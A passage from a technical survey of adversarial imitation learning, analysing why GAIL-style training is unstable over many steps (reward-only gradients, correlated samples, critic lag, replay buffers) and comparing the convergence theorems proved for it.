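| The classifier's gradient reaches the generator | The policy gets only reward values | A learned model or a differentiable simulator |
| Samples are independent | Each state depends on the one before | Larger batches, frequent restarts |
| All generators tie when D is one half | Longer episodes may earn more | A learned reward for ended episodes |
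| The payoff is convex in the generated distribution | It is convex in the occupancy measure, but not in the action probabilities | Mixtures of policies, varied starting states |
| Simplified models treat each sample separately | A reward in one state changes the value of actions elsewhere | Analysing all pairs together |
| Gradients change at a moderate rate | Sensitivity grows with the horizon | Smaller steps, limits on policy changes |
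| There are two learners | The critic is a third | A faster critic, a penalty on the classifier |
| The classifier sees the current generator's samples | Replayed samples come from old policies | A short buffer, replay on both sides |

### Reward values in place of gradients

Unlike a GAN's generator, a policy normally receives only a reward for each pair it visits. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, which introduced the method called GAIL-DAC above. The same is still true of *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk.

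The resulting noise is visible even in the one-state problem with continuous actions, where the learner's action a has mean θ and standard deviation σ. With the reward wa, the true gradient is w. If a program can differentiate the reward with respect to the action, every sample gives exactly w. If it sees only the reward's value, it can use the estimate

(a − θ)/σ² × (reward − b)

where b is a baseline, a constant that reduces the noise without changing the average. Even with the best baseline, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.4 times the size of w. Without a baseline, the estimate can be useless. At the desired state, GAIL's reward is 0.69 for every action and the true gradient is zero, but for σ = 0.1 the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.9. In longer tasks, the randomness of later states and actions adds more noise.

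Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restore the missing gradient in two steps. They write the action as the policy's mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, so the gradient can pass through the action to the policy's parameters. They also train a model f(s,a) to predict the next state, which lets the gradient reach earlier actions. If J is the total discounted reward from state s onwards, its derivative along a run is

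J_s = r_s + r_a π_s + γ J′_s ( f_s + f_a π_s )

Subscripts denote derivatives, π gives the action chosen in each state, and J′_s is the derivative of J at the next state. Working backwards from the end of a run gives the effect of each action on all later rewards.

With four demonstrations on Hopper, this method scored 3,670, compared with 3,614 for GAIL. The difference is small, and Baram and colleagues took GAIL's score from Ho and Ermon's paper. They point out that the model, like the classifier, must learn from data whose distribution keeps changing. Errors in the model cause errors in the gradient.

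A differentiable simulator makes a learned model unnecessary, but its gradients can still be unreliable. They contain a product with one factor per time step. If each factor is 1.1, the product is 21 after 32 steps and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. Realistic, stiff ground contact also makes the forces change abruptly with the position of the foot, so two nearly identical runs can have very different gradients.

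Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, limit the product by differentiating through short windows and using a critic to estimate the rewards beyond them. When a foot makes stiff contact, they simulate several copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities, then average the resulting states, which also averages the gradients. They trained a humanoid robot's policy this way on rewards from a classifier, and it worked on the real robot without further training. They also report needing fewer samples and less time than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses only reward values.

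These repairs reduce noise, but they don't add damping. In the linear one-state game, the players circle even with exact gradients.

### Correlated samples

The theorems for GANs with noisy gradients assume that the errors average to zero given all earlier steps. A GAN can satisfy this by drawing fresh random inputs at every step. Its images change as the generator learns, but the distribution of the random inputs stays fixed.

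In imitation, each state leads to the next, so consecutive samples are similar. If the correlation between two samples falls by 1% for each time step between them, an average over 5,000 consecutive samples is only about as precise as an average over 25 independent ones.

The samples can also be biased. If the car has just landed in the ditch, the next samples will come from the ditch too, even if the current policy would rarely end up there. If the policy changes in the middle of a run, the states that follow still partly reflect the old policy's choices.

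Guan and colleagues analyse algorithms that learn from a single continuous run. They assume that under every policy, the distribution of states approaches its long-run form at a geometric rate. Under this assumption, the error from correlated samples in one algorithm, which uses ordinary policy gradients, shrinks like 1/√B, where B is the number of samples per batch, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. If the environment can be reset, starting new episodes frequently also helps, because separate episodes under the same policy are independent.

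### Episodes that end early

The zero in the lower right corner of the Jacobian depends on all generators scoring the same when D is one half. Policies score the same there only if every run has the same discounted length.

Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. At D = ½, GAIL's reward is 0.69 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.38. A learner that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets 2.73. The expert's policy is therefore not a fixed point of training, even without an entropy bonus. AIRL's reward is zero at D = ½, so all routes have the same return.

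Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an absorbing state, where the learner keeps receiving a reward from the classifier. When D = ½, every run then has the same total reward again.

### Convex in one description, not in another

GAIL's game is convex-concave only when the policy is described by its occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) shows that the set of possible occupancy measures is convex. But algorithms usually adjust action probabilities or network weights instead.

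With a single decision, the payoff is also linear in the action probabilities, but this changes with repeated decisions. In the earlier task, the learner has to go right twice to reach a goal. If it goes right with probability q₁ at the first decision and q₂ at the second, it reaches the goal with probability q₁q₂, or q² when both probabilities equal q. The payoff that the policy minimises therefore curves downwards in q when the reward at the goal is positive and upwards when it is negative, so the payoff's shape changes as the classifier learns.

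At q₁ = q₂ = 0, the learner never reaches the goal, but the gradient is zero because each probability matters only if the other is positive. A gradient method that adjusts the probabilities directly can therefore get stuck at the worst policy.

Guan and colleagues handle non-convexity with a property called gradient dominance, which means that a policy's distance in value from the best policy is at most a constant times the improvement that the current gradient predicts. A policy with zero gradient must then be optimal. The example violates this because a learner that always goes left never sees the second decision. If a few episodes start at the second decision, the learner has a reason to increase q₂, which then gives it a reason to increase q₁. Varied starting states can therefore fix the problem if the environment allows them.

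Non-convexity also affects which player can safely go first. Swamy and colleagues note that the order of play does not matter for certain representations of the policy, such as weights on a mixture of policies, or the probability of each whole sequence of actions, where each action may depend only on the states seen so far. They do not claim this for network weights.

As in GANs, non-convexity is harmless near the desired state, provided all policies score equally there. Farther from that state, repeated decisions add curvature that a one-step problem doesn't have.

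### Rewards that affect distant choices

In the one-step version of C-GAIL's equations, each equation refers to a single state-action pair, so Luo and colleagues can study the pairs separately. In the full version, π(a|s) changes at the rate ρ_π(s) A(s,a), and both factors link the decision in s to decisions in other states. The occupancy ρ_π(s) depends on the policy in every state that can lead to s, and the advantage A(s,a) depends on the rewards and the policy in every state that can follow.

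Suppose a first choice leads to state B or state C, and both the expert and the learner choose each action with probability ½ in every state. The classifier's only error is that it makes the reward for one action in B too high by 0.2. This raises the value of B by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, going to B looks better than going to C by 0.09, so the learner starts to visit B more often. In the one-step equations, this error wouldn't change the first choice.

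As the learner visits B more often, ρ_π rises for both actions there, and the classifier lowers D for both, including the one whose reward was correct. Correcting a single mistake can therefore disturb rewards and choices in many states.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier analyses and controllers for GANs don't apply to GAIL. This is right for the pair-by-pair method but too strong for local stability. The matrix R already includes every effect of one choice on the occupancy of other states, so the Jacobian at the start of this section covers the linked equations. Estimating the advantages is still difficult, since their exact values are rarely available to a program.

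### Longer horizons and smaller steps

Guan and colleagues calculate how quickly the players' gradients can change when the policy's parameters are its action probabilities. They give four constants, one for each combination of a player's gradient and a player's parameters. The table shows the part of each constant that depends on γ.

| Constant | Gradient | Parameters that change | Scales as | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
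|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁₁ | policy | policy | 1/(1 − γ)² | 100 | 10,000 |
| L₁₂ | policy | reward | 1/(1 − γ)² | 100 | 10,000 |
| L₂₁ | reward | policy | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 | 100 |
| L₂₂ | reward | reward | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 | 100 |

A change in the reward affects the policy's gradient in two ways, each of which contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). It changes the value of an action through all the steps that follow, and the learner may take that action at many different times.

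For ordinary policy gradients, the theorem of Guan and colleagues uses the step size

1/( L₁₁ + L₁₂L₂₁/μ )

for the policy, where μ is the minimum curvature of the payoff in the reward's parameters. The product L₁₂L₂₁ grows like 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore make the permitted step a thousand times smaller. The reward's step size is μ/(4L₂₂²), which becomes up to a hundred times smaller. The reward thus needs to learn about ten times faster relative to the policy than before. It also takes several steps for each policy step, and the bound on their number grows like 1/(1 − γ)².

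These are worst-case bounds, but real problems can be this sensitive. If the car gets a reward of 1 for every step in its lane and swerves with probability x at each step, the value of its policy is 1/(1 − γ(1 − x)). At x = 0, the slope of this value with respect to x is −90 for γ = 0.9 and −9,900 for γ = 0.99.

The curvature at the same point is 1,620 for γ = 0.9 and about two million for γ = 0.99, so it grows like 1/(1 − γ)³. This is faster than the table suggests because L₁₁ and L₂₁ also contain a factor that depends on how long the effects of a starting state last. The car can never leave the ditch, so here that factor is on the order of 1/(1 − γ).

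One partial fix is to limit how far the action probabilities can move in each update. In the version of GAIL with TRPO that Guan and colleagues study, the policy's step size shrinks only in proportion to 1 − γ. Lowering the discount factor also reduces the sensitivity, but it makes the learner give less weight to later consequences of its actions.

### When two policies share an environment

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that players who follow their policy gradients may almost always avoid the Nash equilibrium, even if they start very close to it and take arbitrarily small steps. In these games, several players influence a shared system whose state changes linearly, and each player's cost is quadratic in the state and its own action. Such results may look like evidence against convergence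 in imitation, but they are about other games with many steps.

To see how common the problem is, they sampled 1,000 systems for each of many settings, with two players and two state variables. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium repelled almost all nearby runs in 0% to 25% of the systems. In two of these games, simulated players ended up in cycles, and averaging their policies over time didn't produce an equilibrium either.

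Imitation differs from these games in two ways. First, only the learner acts in the environment, while the classifier changes the reward. Second, GAIL's payoff is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the off-diagonal blocks of the Jacobian have opposite signs, so they cancel when one calculates whether the distance to the equilibrium grows. The diagonal blocks can't make that distance grow at a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone. In games where each player has its own cost, the off-diagonal blocks needn't cancel.

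Mazumdar and colleagues themselves note that zero-sum linear-quadratic games always have local convergence. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global convergence for algorithms in which one player leads and uses natural gradients, which account for how a change in parameters affects the policy. So neither repeated decisions nor a non-convex set of policies rules out convergence. But the convergence benefits of a zero-sum game depend on having only two learners, with opposite goals.

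### The critic as a third learner

In most modern systems, the policy responds to a critic rather than directly to the classifier, and the critic needs time to learn each new reward. The critic is trained to predict accurately, so the game with all three learners isn't zero-sum.

The one-state game with p = ½ and AIRL's reward can illustrate the effect. Let c be the critic's estimate of u, the difference between the two actions' rewards, and let k be the critic's speed relative to the policy's. Near the rest point,

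dc/dt = k(u − c)

dθ/dt = c/4

With a linear payoff and equal learning rates for the policy and classifier, du/dt = −θ/2 as before. The eigenvalues now solve

s³ + ks² + k/8 = 0

All solutions of a cubic s³ + As² + Bs + C have negative real parts only if A, B and C are positive and AB is greater than C. Here B is zero, so the rest point is unstable for every finite k. Without a critic, the players circled the rest point at a constant distance, but any lag in the critic turns the circle into an outward spiral. When the classifier reverses the reward, the critic's old estimate keeps pushing the policy in the previous direction for a while, so the policy overshoots further.

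With the logistic payoff and step-size ratio m, the equation is

s³ + (k + m/4)s² + (km/4)s + km/16 = 0

and the rest point is stable only if

k + m/4 > 1/4

This holds for any critic speed if the classifier learns at least as fast as the policy. If the classifier learns 30 times more slowly than the policy, it holds only if the critic's k is above 0.24. The table shows how long the distance from the rest point takes to halve or double.

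| Critic speed k | Linear, m = 1 | Logistic, m = 1 | Logistic, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lag | constant | halves in 5.5 | halves in 55 |
| 10 | doubles in 111 | halves in 5.7 | halves in 57 |
| 1 | doubles in 13 | halves in 7.7 | halves in 74 |
| 0.1 | doubles in 8 | halves in 75 | doubles in 97 |

This is an illustration, not a theorem about GAIL. The game has one state, and the critic's only error is its delay. In longer tasks, critics can be much slower than their learning rates suggest because they learn by bootstrapping. If a state always leads back to itself with reward r, the critic's estimate V changes at the rate

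k(r + γV − V) = k(r − (1 − γ)V)

With γ = 0.99, an error in V therefore takes 100 times as long to disappear as it would without bootstrapping. Errors that are the same for all actions don't affect the policy, and the critic may learn the differences between actions sooner. But when these differences depend on rewards far in the future, the delay can affect the policy.

One repair is to update the critic more often than the policy, and another is to damp the classifier. In the linear game, a penalty on the squared scores with weight κ = 0.1 makes the rest point stable if k is greater than 1.15. Kostrikov and colleagues remove a different source of delay by recalculating rewards with the latest classifier whenever their algorithm reuses old experience, so the critic doesn't train on outdated rewards.

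### Old policies in the replay buffer

Kostrikov and colleagues report that reusing experience reduces the interaction needed by about a factor of ten on average. Their algorithm keeps past state-action pairs in a replay buffer and trains the classifier, the policy and the critic on samples from it. The formula for the best classifier then uses ρ_B, the average occupancy measure of the policies in the buffer, instead of ρ_π.

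This classifier can mislead a learner that already matches the expert. Suppose the expert and the learner both pick action 1 with probability 0.9, but earlier policies picked it half the time. The classifier trained on the old data has D(1) = 0.64 and D(2) = 0.17. Its reward strongly favours action 1, so the learner overshoots 0.9. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes more generally that this kind of training doesn't guarantee successful imitation, especially when the data in the buffer differ greatly from the current policy's.

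In the one-state game, replay has the same effect as a slow critic. If the buffer's average policy approaches the current policy at rate k and the critic has no lag, the eigenvalues solve the same cubic equations as above. The linear game spirals outwards, and the logistic game is stable only if k + m/4 exceeds 1/4. These equations are the same whether the delay occurs before or after the classifier.

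Weighting each old pair by how much more or less often the current policy visits it than earlier policies did could correct the mismatch. Kostrikov and colleagues leave these weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates very noisy, and found that the algorithm worked well without them.

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) instead adds replayed samples to both sides of the comparison. If a fraction α of the data on each side comes from the buffer, the two sides are

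(1 − α)ρ_E + αρ_B and (1 − α)ρ_π + αρ_B

They are equal exactly when ρ_π = ρ_E, whatever the buffer contains, so the expert's policy remains optimal. In the paper's experiments, α was only 0.1.

A simpler fix is to keep the buffer short. Chen and colleagues study an algorithm with a linear payoff that trains the reward on data from the N most recent policies, which provides N times as much data as the current policy alone. The policy changes by an amount on the order of 1/√K per round, where K is the planned number of rounds, so recent policies are similar to the current one. Low regret is still guaranteed if N grows more slowly than √K. With H steps per episode and A available actions, the mismatch between recent policies and the current one adds an error on the order of H²AN/√K per round.

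Balancing the two effects gives a best N on the order of

( S/(HAB) )^(1/3)

where S is the number of states and B the number of new runs per round. In their experiments on a square grid, the learner had to cross a room of up to 9 × 9 cells. With N = 32, it matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions. With N = 1, it needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more than that in the larger ones.

Chen and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theory, because larger rooms needed larger buffers. But ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives less than 1 for the 9 × 9 room, where S = 81, H = 27 and A = 5. The bound therefore seems too pessimistic for replay. On three simulated robots, all the buffers they tried also did better than N = 1, although the theorem doesn't cover the neural networks used there.

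Work on real robots provides similar evidence. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with a learned model of the environment and a planner that compares possible action sequences before each move. In simulation, a version without replay learned more slowly and less stably. Training on old data also keeps the reward meaningful in states that the current policy no longer visits but a planner may still need to evaluate.

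Replay alone wasn't enough, however. Without the model or the planner, the system never succeeded on the real robots. With the model but no planner, its success rate at pushing a block was 64% at the best saved point in training but only 34% at the end. The full system reached 100% and ended at 62%, so its final policy was still much worse than its best one.

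## What has been proved for imitation over many steps

Several theorems guarantee global convergence for adversarial imitation, but they differ in what converges and in whether the guarantee covers the last policy of a run. The stronger results require more restrictive assumptions about the environment or the reward.

### Linear dynamics

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, study the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state x and the action a are vectors, and at each step

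x_{t+1} = A xₜ + B aₜ

cost = xₜᵀQxₜ + aₜᵀRaₜ

where a cost is a negative reward. The policy is a = −Kx, so the matrix K contains all its parameters. The expert uses the best K for some unknown Q and R. The payoff is the learner's total cost minus the expert's, minus a strongly convex regulariser ψ(Q, R), which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The total cost is not convex in K, but for given Q and R only the best K has a zero gradient.

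Each round takes one gradient step on K and then one on Q and R, which stay within fixed bounds. All gradients are exact. If the initial K keeps the system stable, the iterates converge to a unique saddle point, so the theorem covers the last policy. The smallest squared gradient up to round n is at most a constant divided by n, and eventually the distance to the saddle point shrinks by a constant factor per round.

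The step-size ratio m must lie between two bounds. If Q and R change too quickly, K may drift to a value that makes the system unstable and the total cost infinite. If they change too slowly, the proof fails. The proof can't use the payoff itself to measure progress, because one player raises it while the other lowers it. Cai and colleagues therefore add the squared lengths of the players' latest steps, and this sum falls in every round only if m is high enough.

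The two bounds are compatible if all the allowed costs are large enough, but the argument for this works only if the range of allowed costs doesn't widen as the costs grow. Large allowed costs then differ little relative to their size and lead to nearly the same K, so the learner has little left to learn.

The policy at the saddle point may also differ from the expert's. Cai and colleagues show that the two match when ψ is zero, but their convergence theorem requires a strongly convex ψ. If K equals the expert's, the two total costs cancel and leave only −ψ, so the other player must choose the Q and R that minimise ψ. The saddle point therefore matches the expert's policy only if the expert's K is optimal for that Q and R.

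For example, let the state be a single number with x_{t+1} = xₜ + aₜ and x₀ = 1. An expert with K = 0.5 is optimal when Q is half of R. The regulariser c(Q − 1)² + c(R − 1)² moves the saddle point away from the expert's policy, to K = 0.535 for c = 0.1 and K = 0.598 for c = 1. In the linear one-state game, a penalty on the scores did not move the policy, because all policies tie when the reward is zero. Here Q and R must be positive definite, so no allowed cost makes all policies tie.

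### Any smooth policy, but only a small gradient

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers nonlinear environments and neural-network policies. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the weight vector ω has bounded norm, and the payoff includes the penalty −(μ/2)‖ω‖². Training alternates single gradient steps on the policy and on ω. The gradient estimates must be unbiased with bounded variance, and under every policy the state distribution must approach its long-run form at a geometric rate.

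After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, at least one round has an expected squared gradient of at most ε. Each round needs a batch of about 1/ε samples, so the total is about 1/ε². The theorem also requires

m ≥ (30L + 5)/μ

where L bounds how fast the policy's gradient changes with its parameters. At μ = 0.3, the value in the paper's experiments, the reward has to learn at least 17 times as fast as the policy. This agrees with the small games, where a payoff that is curved in the reward favours a fast classifier.

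Chen and colleagues call this global convergence because the run can start anywhere, but it may end at a bad policy. For example, in the task where the learner has to go right twice, a learner that adjusts its action probabilities directly has a zero gradient when it always goes left.

A separate theorem in the same paper deals with limited demonstrations. If a policy nearly minimises the worst-case gap to n recordings of T steps each, its gap to the expert exceeds the smallest possible gap by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√(nT). A richer class of rewards increases this excess, but a narrow class may fail to distinguish the learner from the expert. A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the policy nearly minimises the gap to the recordings, so the two theorems together don't bound the gap between the expert and the policy that training finds.

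### Very wide networks

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) bounds the imitation gap. The policy, the reward and the Q-function are two-layer ReLU networks that start from the same random weights. In each round, a critic estimates Q, then the policy takes one natural-gradient step and the reward takes one ordinary gradient step. The number of actions is finite, and the transition probabilities are linear in an infinite family of features, which is less restrictive than the linear-quadratic setting.

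The output is a mixture of the T policies. Its expected worst-case gap is on the order of 1/√T, plus several approximation errors and a term proportional to the regulariser's weight, which can be zero. The payoff doesn't have to be curved in the reward, because the theorem is about a mixture.

The proof is a regret argument. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's policy to the learner's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Whenever the expert outperforms the learner under the current reward, the policy step reduces this divergence in proportion to the expert's lead, up to small errors. The first policy is uniform, so with A actions the divergence starts at no more than log A, which limits the expert's total lead over the run. A similar argument with squared distances bounds the regret of the reward.

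The networks have to be extremely wide, so that they behave almost like linear functions of their weights. The required width is proportional to T⁶. For 1,500 rounds, the most that Ho and Ermon ran, this is about 10¹⁹ hidden units, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the learner never stops visiting the states the expert visits. According to the main text, a batch size proportional to T is enough, but the error in one of the lemmas shrinks too slowly for that and would require a batch size proportional to T².

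### Finite environments with a curved payoff

Guan and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions. They allow almost any transition rule, and the reward can be nonlinear in its parameters ω. They mainly require the payoff F(π, ω) to be strongly concave in ω, meaning that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction.

They list linear rewards as a special case, but a linear payoff has no curvature, so it meets the condition only after one subtracts a strongly convex regulariser such as (μ/2)‖ω‖². The logistic payoff with a separate score for each state-action pair has curvature even without a regulariser, equal to (ρ_E + ρ_π)D(1 − D) for each pair. This curvature stays above a fixed μ under every policy only if the scores are bounded and the expert visits every pair, so the condition fails if the expert never takes some action.

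The algorithm consists of two nested loops. In each of T rounds:

1. It picks ω at random.
2. It takes K gradient steps on ω, each with B pairs from the expert and B from the learner.
3. It updates the policy once against the resulting reward.

Strong concavity makes the distance to the best ω shrink exponentially with K, apart from sampling error. K therefore only has to grow like log(1/ε), and the policy always trains against something close to the classifier's best response.

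The policy update can take any of four forms, and the table lists one of them with and without an entropy bonus of weight τ. The rates leave out logarithms and constants. The constants in the number of rounds grow like 1/(1 − γ)² or 1/(1 − γ)³.

| Policy update | What one step does | Error after T rounds | Samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | Follows the gradient, then returns to the nearest valid probabilities | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
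| Frank–Wolfe | Shifts some probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated Q | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| TRPO | Multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), then rescales | 1/√T | 1/ε³ |
| TRPO with entropy bonus | Does the same with Q − τ log π in place of Q | 1/T | 1/ε² |
| Natural gradient | Moves the parameters of any smooth policy | 1/√T, plus an approximation error | 1/ε⁴ |

Projected gradient needs 10,000 times as many samples to cut the error tenfold, while TRPO with an entropy bonus needs only 100 times as many. The faster rate applies to a different game, because the bonus is part of the objective. If the objective also includes a penalty on the reward, the solution is generally not the expert's policy.

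### From a zero gradient to a global optimum

For the projected-gradient and Frank–Wolfe updates, the proof relies on gradient dominance, which makes any policy with a zero gradient globally optimal. To see where this property comes from, take a fixed reward r first, and let π\* be the best policy under r. If A(s,a) is the advantage of action a under the current policy π, then

V(π\*, r) − V(π, r) = Σₛ ρ_{π\*}(s) Σₐ π\*(a|s) A(s,a) ≤ Σₛ ρ_{π\*}(s) maxₐ A(s,a)

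The gradient predicts how much the policy could gain by changing its action probabilities. The largest gain it can predict is

Σₛ ρ_π(s) maxₐ A(s,a)

Both sums contain the same terms, none of them negative, but with different weights. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, ρ_π(s) is at least that probability. Since ρ_{π\*}(s) is at most 1/(1 − γ), the policy's shortfall is at most C times the predicted gain, where

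C = 1 / ( (1 − γ) · smallest starting probability )

Now let the reward change with the policy. As before, φ(π) is the payoff after the best response, in this case the best ω. Let ω\* be the best response to the current policy π, and let π₀ be the policy that minimises φ. Since φ(π₀) is at least F(π₀, ω\*),

φ(π) − φ(π₀) ≤ F(π, ω\*) − F(π₀, ω\*)

The right side is at most the shortfall of π under the reward given by ω\*. The gradient of φ equals the gradient of F with ω held at ω\*, so the bound for a fixed reward also holds for φ.

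For 10,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, C is a million. If some state has zero starting probability, C is infinite. The constants in these two theorems contain C, but Guan and colleagues do not list positive starting probabilities as an assumption.

All these theorems bound the average of φ over the rounds, so the bound holds in expectation for a policy drawn at random from the run. It also holds for the mixture of all the policies, because φ is convex in the occupancy measure. With exact gradients and an exactly optimal ω in every round, projected gradient steps would never increase φ, so the last policy would be at least as good as the average. With sampled gradients φ can increase, so the theorems don't guarantee that the bound holds for the last policy.

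### What the regulariser costs

The final imitation gap also depends on the size of the regulariser. Suppose that ψ is never negative and that φ comes within ε of its minimum. That minimum is at most zero, because the expert's policy makes the gap zero for every reward. It follows that, for every allowed reward, the gap minus ψ(ω) is at most ε. The worst-case gap is therefore at most

max over ω of ψ(ω) + ε

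and more training only reduces ε. If ‖ω‖ is at most 1 and ψ = (μ/2)‖ω‖² with μ = 0.1, the regulariser contributes up to 0.05.

A smaller μ reduces this term but makes the best reward more sensitive to small changes in the policy and to sampling noise. If μ shrinks in proportion to the desired gap δ, the number of samples grows like 1/δ⁷ instead of 1/δ⁴. The 1/δ⁷ rate comes from tracking μ through the proof for projected gradient with a linear reward, after correcting one step that has L₂₂ where it should have L₁₂.

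For a linear reward with this quadratic regulariser, the general bound is too pessimistic. Let Δ be the expert's expected features minus the learner's. The worst-case gap is then ‖Δ‖, and as long as ‖Δ‖ is at most μ,

φ = ‖Δ‖²/(2μ)

Once ε is small enough, the gap is therefore at most √(2με). For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, this is 0.0045, whereas the general bound gives 0.0501. The gap goes to zero even though μ stays fixed. With the 1/√T rate for φ, however, it shrinks only like T^(−1/4).

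### Limited demonstrations and interaction

Guan and colleagues' algorithm draws new expert data for every reward step. Real systems usually have a fixed set of demonstrations, so researchers later studied how the error depends on the number N of recorded expert episodes and the number K of episodes the learner runs.

Zhou and colleagues compare the main results. OPT-AIL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with general classes of reward and value functions. It combines reward learning with optimism, meaning it overestimates the value of actions it has little data on, so the policy tries them. For an imitation gap of ε, both N and K have to grow like 1/ε². The bound also depends on how long functions that fit all past data can continue to give different values for new state-action pairs.

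MB-AIL, a later method, learns a model of the environment. Its bounds have the same worst-case dependence on ε, but they are second-order, meaning that they depend on the variance and improve when there is little randomness.

In the same comparison, behavioural cloning with a log-likelihood loss achieves a good rate without interaction. N only has to grow like 1/ε if the expert is deterministic. If the expert is stochastic, N has to grow like 1/ε² in the worst case, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general.

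### Dually Regularized AIL

Zhou and colleagues obtain faster rates, even for random experts, by changing the objective. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, regularises both players. The policy pays a cost of τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. With a uniform reference, this is the usual entropy bonus up to a constant. The reward, which lies between −1 and 1, pays

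(α/2) ( β E_E[r²] + (1 − β) E_π[r²] )

where α is the weight of the penalty and β, between 0 and 1, divides it between the expert's pairs and the learner's.

The learner can increase the second part of the penalty, and so lower the payoff, by visiting pairs with large rewards. The algorithm therefore trains the policy on r + α(1 − β)r²/2 instead of r. In each round, it estimates the soft Q-function from all past transitions, working backwards from the last step of an episode. It recalculates the rewards of old transitions and adds a bonus for uncertain pairs. The new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(Q/τ). The algorithm runs this policy for one episode, then updates the reward once by mirror descent, using the fixed demonstrations and the new episode.

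After K rounds, the error is on the order of

1/K + 1/N

up to logarithms, as long as the regularisation weights stay fixed and the function classes aren't too complex. The class of Q-functions must also contain the result of every Bellman update the algorithm can make. Halving the error takes twice as much data, compared with four times under the 1/√K and 1/√N rates.

An example with one parameter shows why the rate is fast. Suppose the true payoff is Δω − αω²/2, but we estimate Δ as Δ + e from the data. We then choose ω = (Δ + e)/α instead of the optimal Δ/α, which lowers the true payoff by e²/(2α). A sampling error e on the order of 1/√N therefore lowers it by only about 1/N. If the payoff is just Δω, with ω between −1 and 1, the error can flip the sign of the chosen ω and lower the payoff by up to 2|e|. The policy's regulariser similarly makes the loss from errors in Q quadratic.

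This rate applies to a regularised gap, which is the total that the two players could gain in the regularised game if each changed its strategy while the other's stayed fixed. The gap can be zero even when the policy differs from the expert's. For example, in the one-state game with p = 0.9, a uniform reference, β = ½ and α = τ = 1, the saddle point, where the gap is zero, is at q = 0.72. With α = τ = 0.1, it is at q = 0.898.

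For episodes of H steps with A actions and a uniform reference, the ordinary imitation gap is at most the regularised gap plus

H ( α/2 + τ log A )

Reducing this extra term to order ε requires shrinking α and τ in proportion to ε. But the error bound contains factors of 1/α and 1/τ, so K and N then have to grow like 1/ε² again. Zhou and colleagues state that their rate is consistent with the known lower bounds because it doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary gap.

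The output is again a mixture, this time of the K policies.

| Source | Environment | Reward or payoff | Rate | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Linear dynamics, exact gradients | Linear, minus a strongly convex regulariser | Eventually a constant factor per round | The last one |
| Chen and colleagues | States mix quickly | Linear, minus a quadratic penalty | Squared gradient of 1/T | The one with the smallest gradient |
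| Zhang and colleagues | Linear in infinitely many features | Extremely wide network | Gap of 1/√T, plus regulariser and approximation errors | Mixture |
| Guan and colleagues | Finite for most updates | Strongly concave in ω | 1/√T, or 1/T with an entropy bonus | Average over the run |
| Zhou and colleagues | Function classes of limited complexity | Quadratic penalty on the reward | Regularised gap of 1/K + 1/N | Mixture |

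### Do the theorems cover deep implementations?

A typical deep implementation trains a neural-network classifier on fixed demonstrations, a neural-network policy with TRPO or PPO, and a critic. The user keeps the last policy.

Such a system can meet some of the assumptions. Clipping the classifier's scores bounds the reward. Restarting the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step makes the distribution of states converge geometrically to its long-run form, because each restart erases the effect of earlier states. Dually Regularized AIL reuses demonstrations and old transitions much as off-policy implementations do. However, its exploration bonus requires finding two functions that agree on past data but disagree as much as possible on a new pair, which is hard with neural networks.

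The curvature condition is harder to meet, because the payoff generally isn't concave in the weights of a neural-network classifier. Chen and colleagues tested a compromise on two simple control tasks and Hopper. They fixed the first two layers of the reward network at random values and trained only the last layer, which makes the reward linear in its trainable weights. Training the whole network gave slightly better policies but tended to be unstable and took longer to converge. This fits the theory, but the fully trained network also had far more trainable parameters, which could have contributed to the instability. Their theorem doesn't cover even the restricted version, because it applies only to plain policy gradients and they updated the policy with PPO.

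The TRPO theorem of Guan and colleagues applies to policies stored as a table of action probabilities, so it is further from practice than it looks. Their algorithm also has to start simulations from chosen state-action pairs to estimate Q, which is rarely possible on a real robot. Their natural-gradient theorem allows sufficiently smooth neural-network policies but still requires a strongly concave payoff and an inner loop that nearly optimises the reward.

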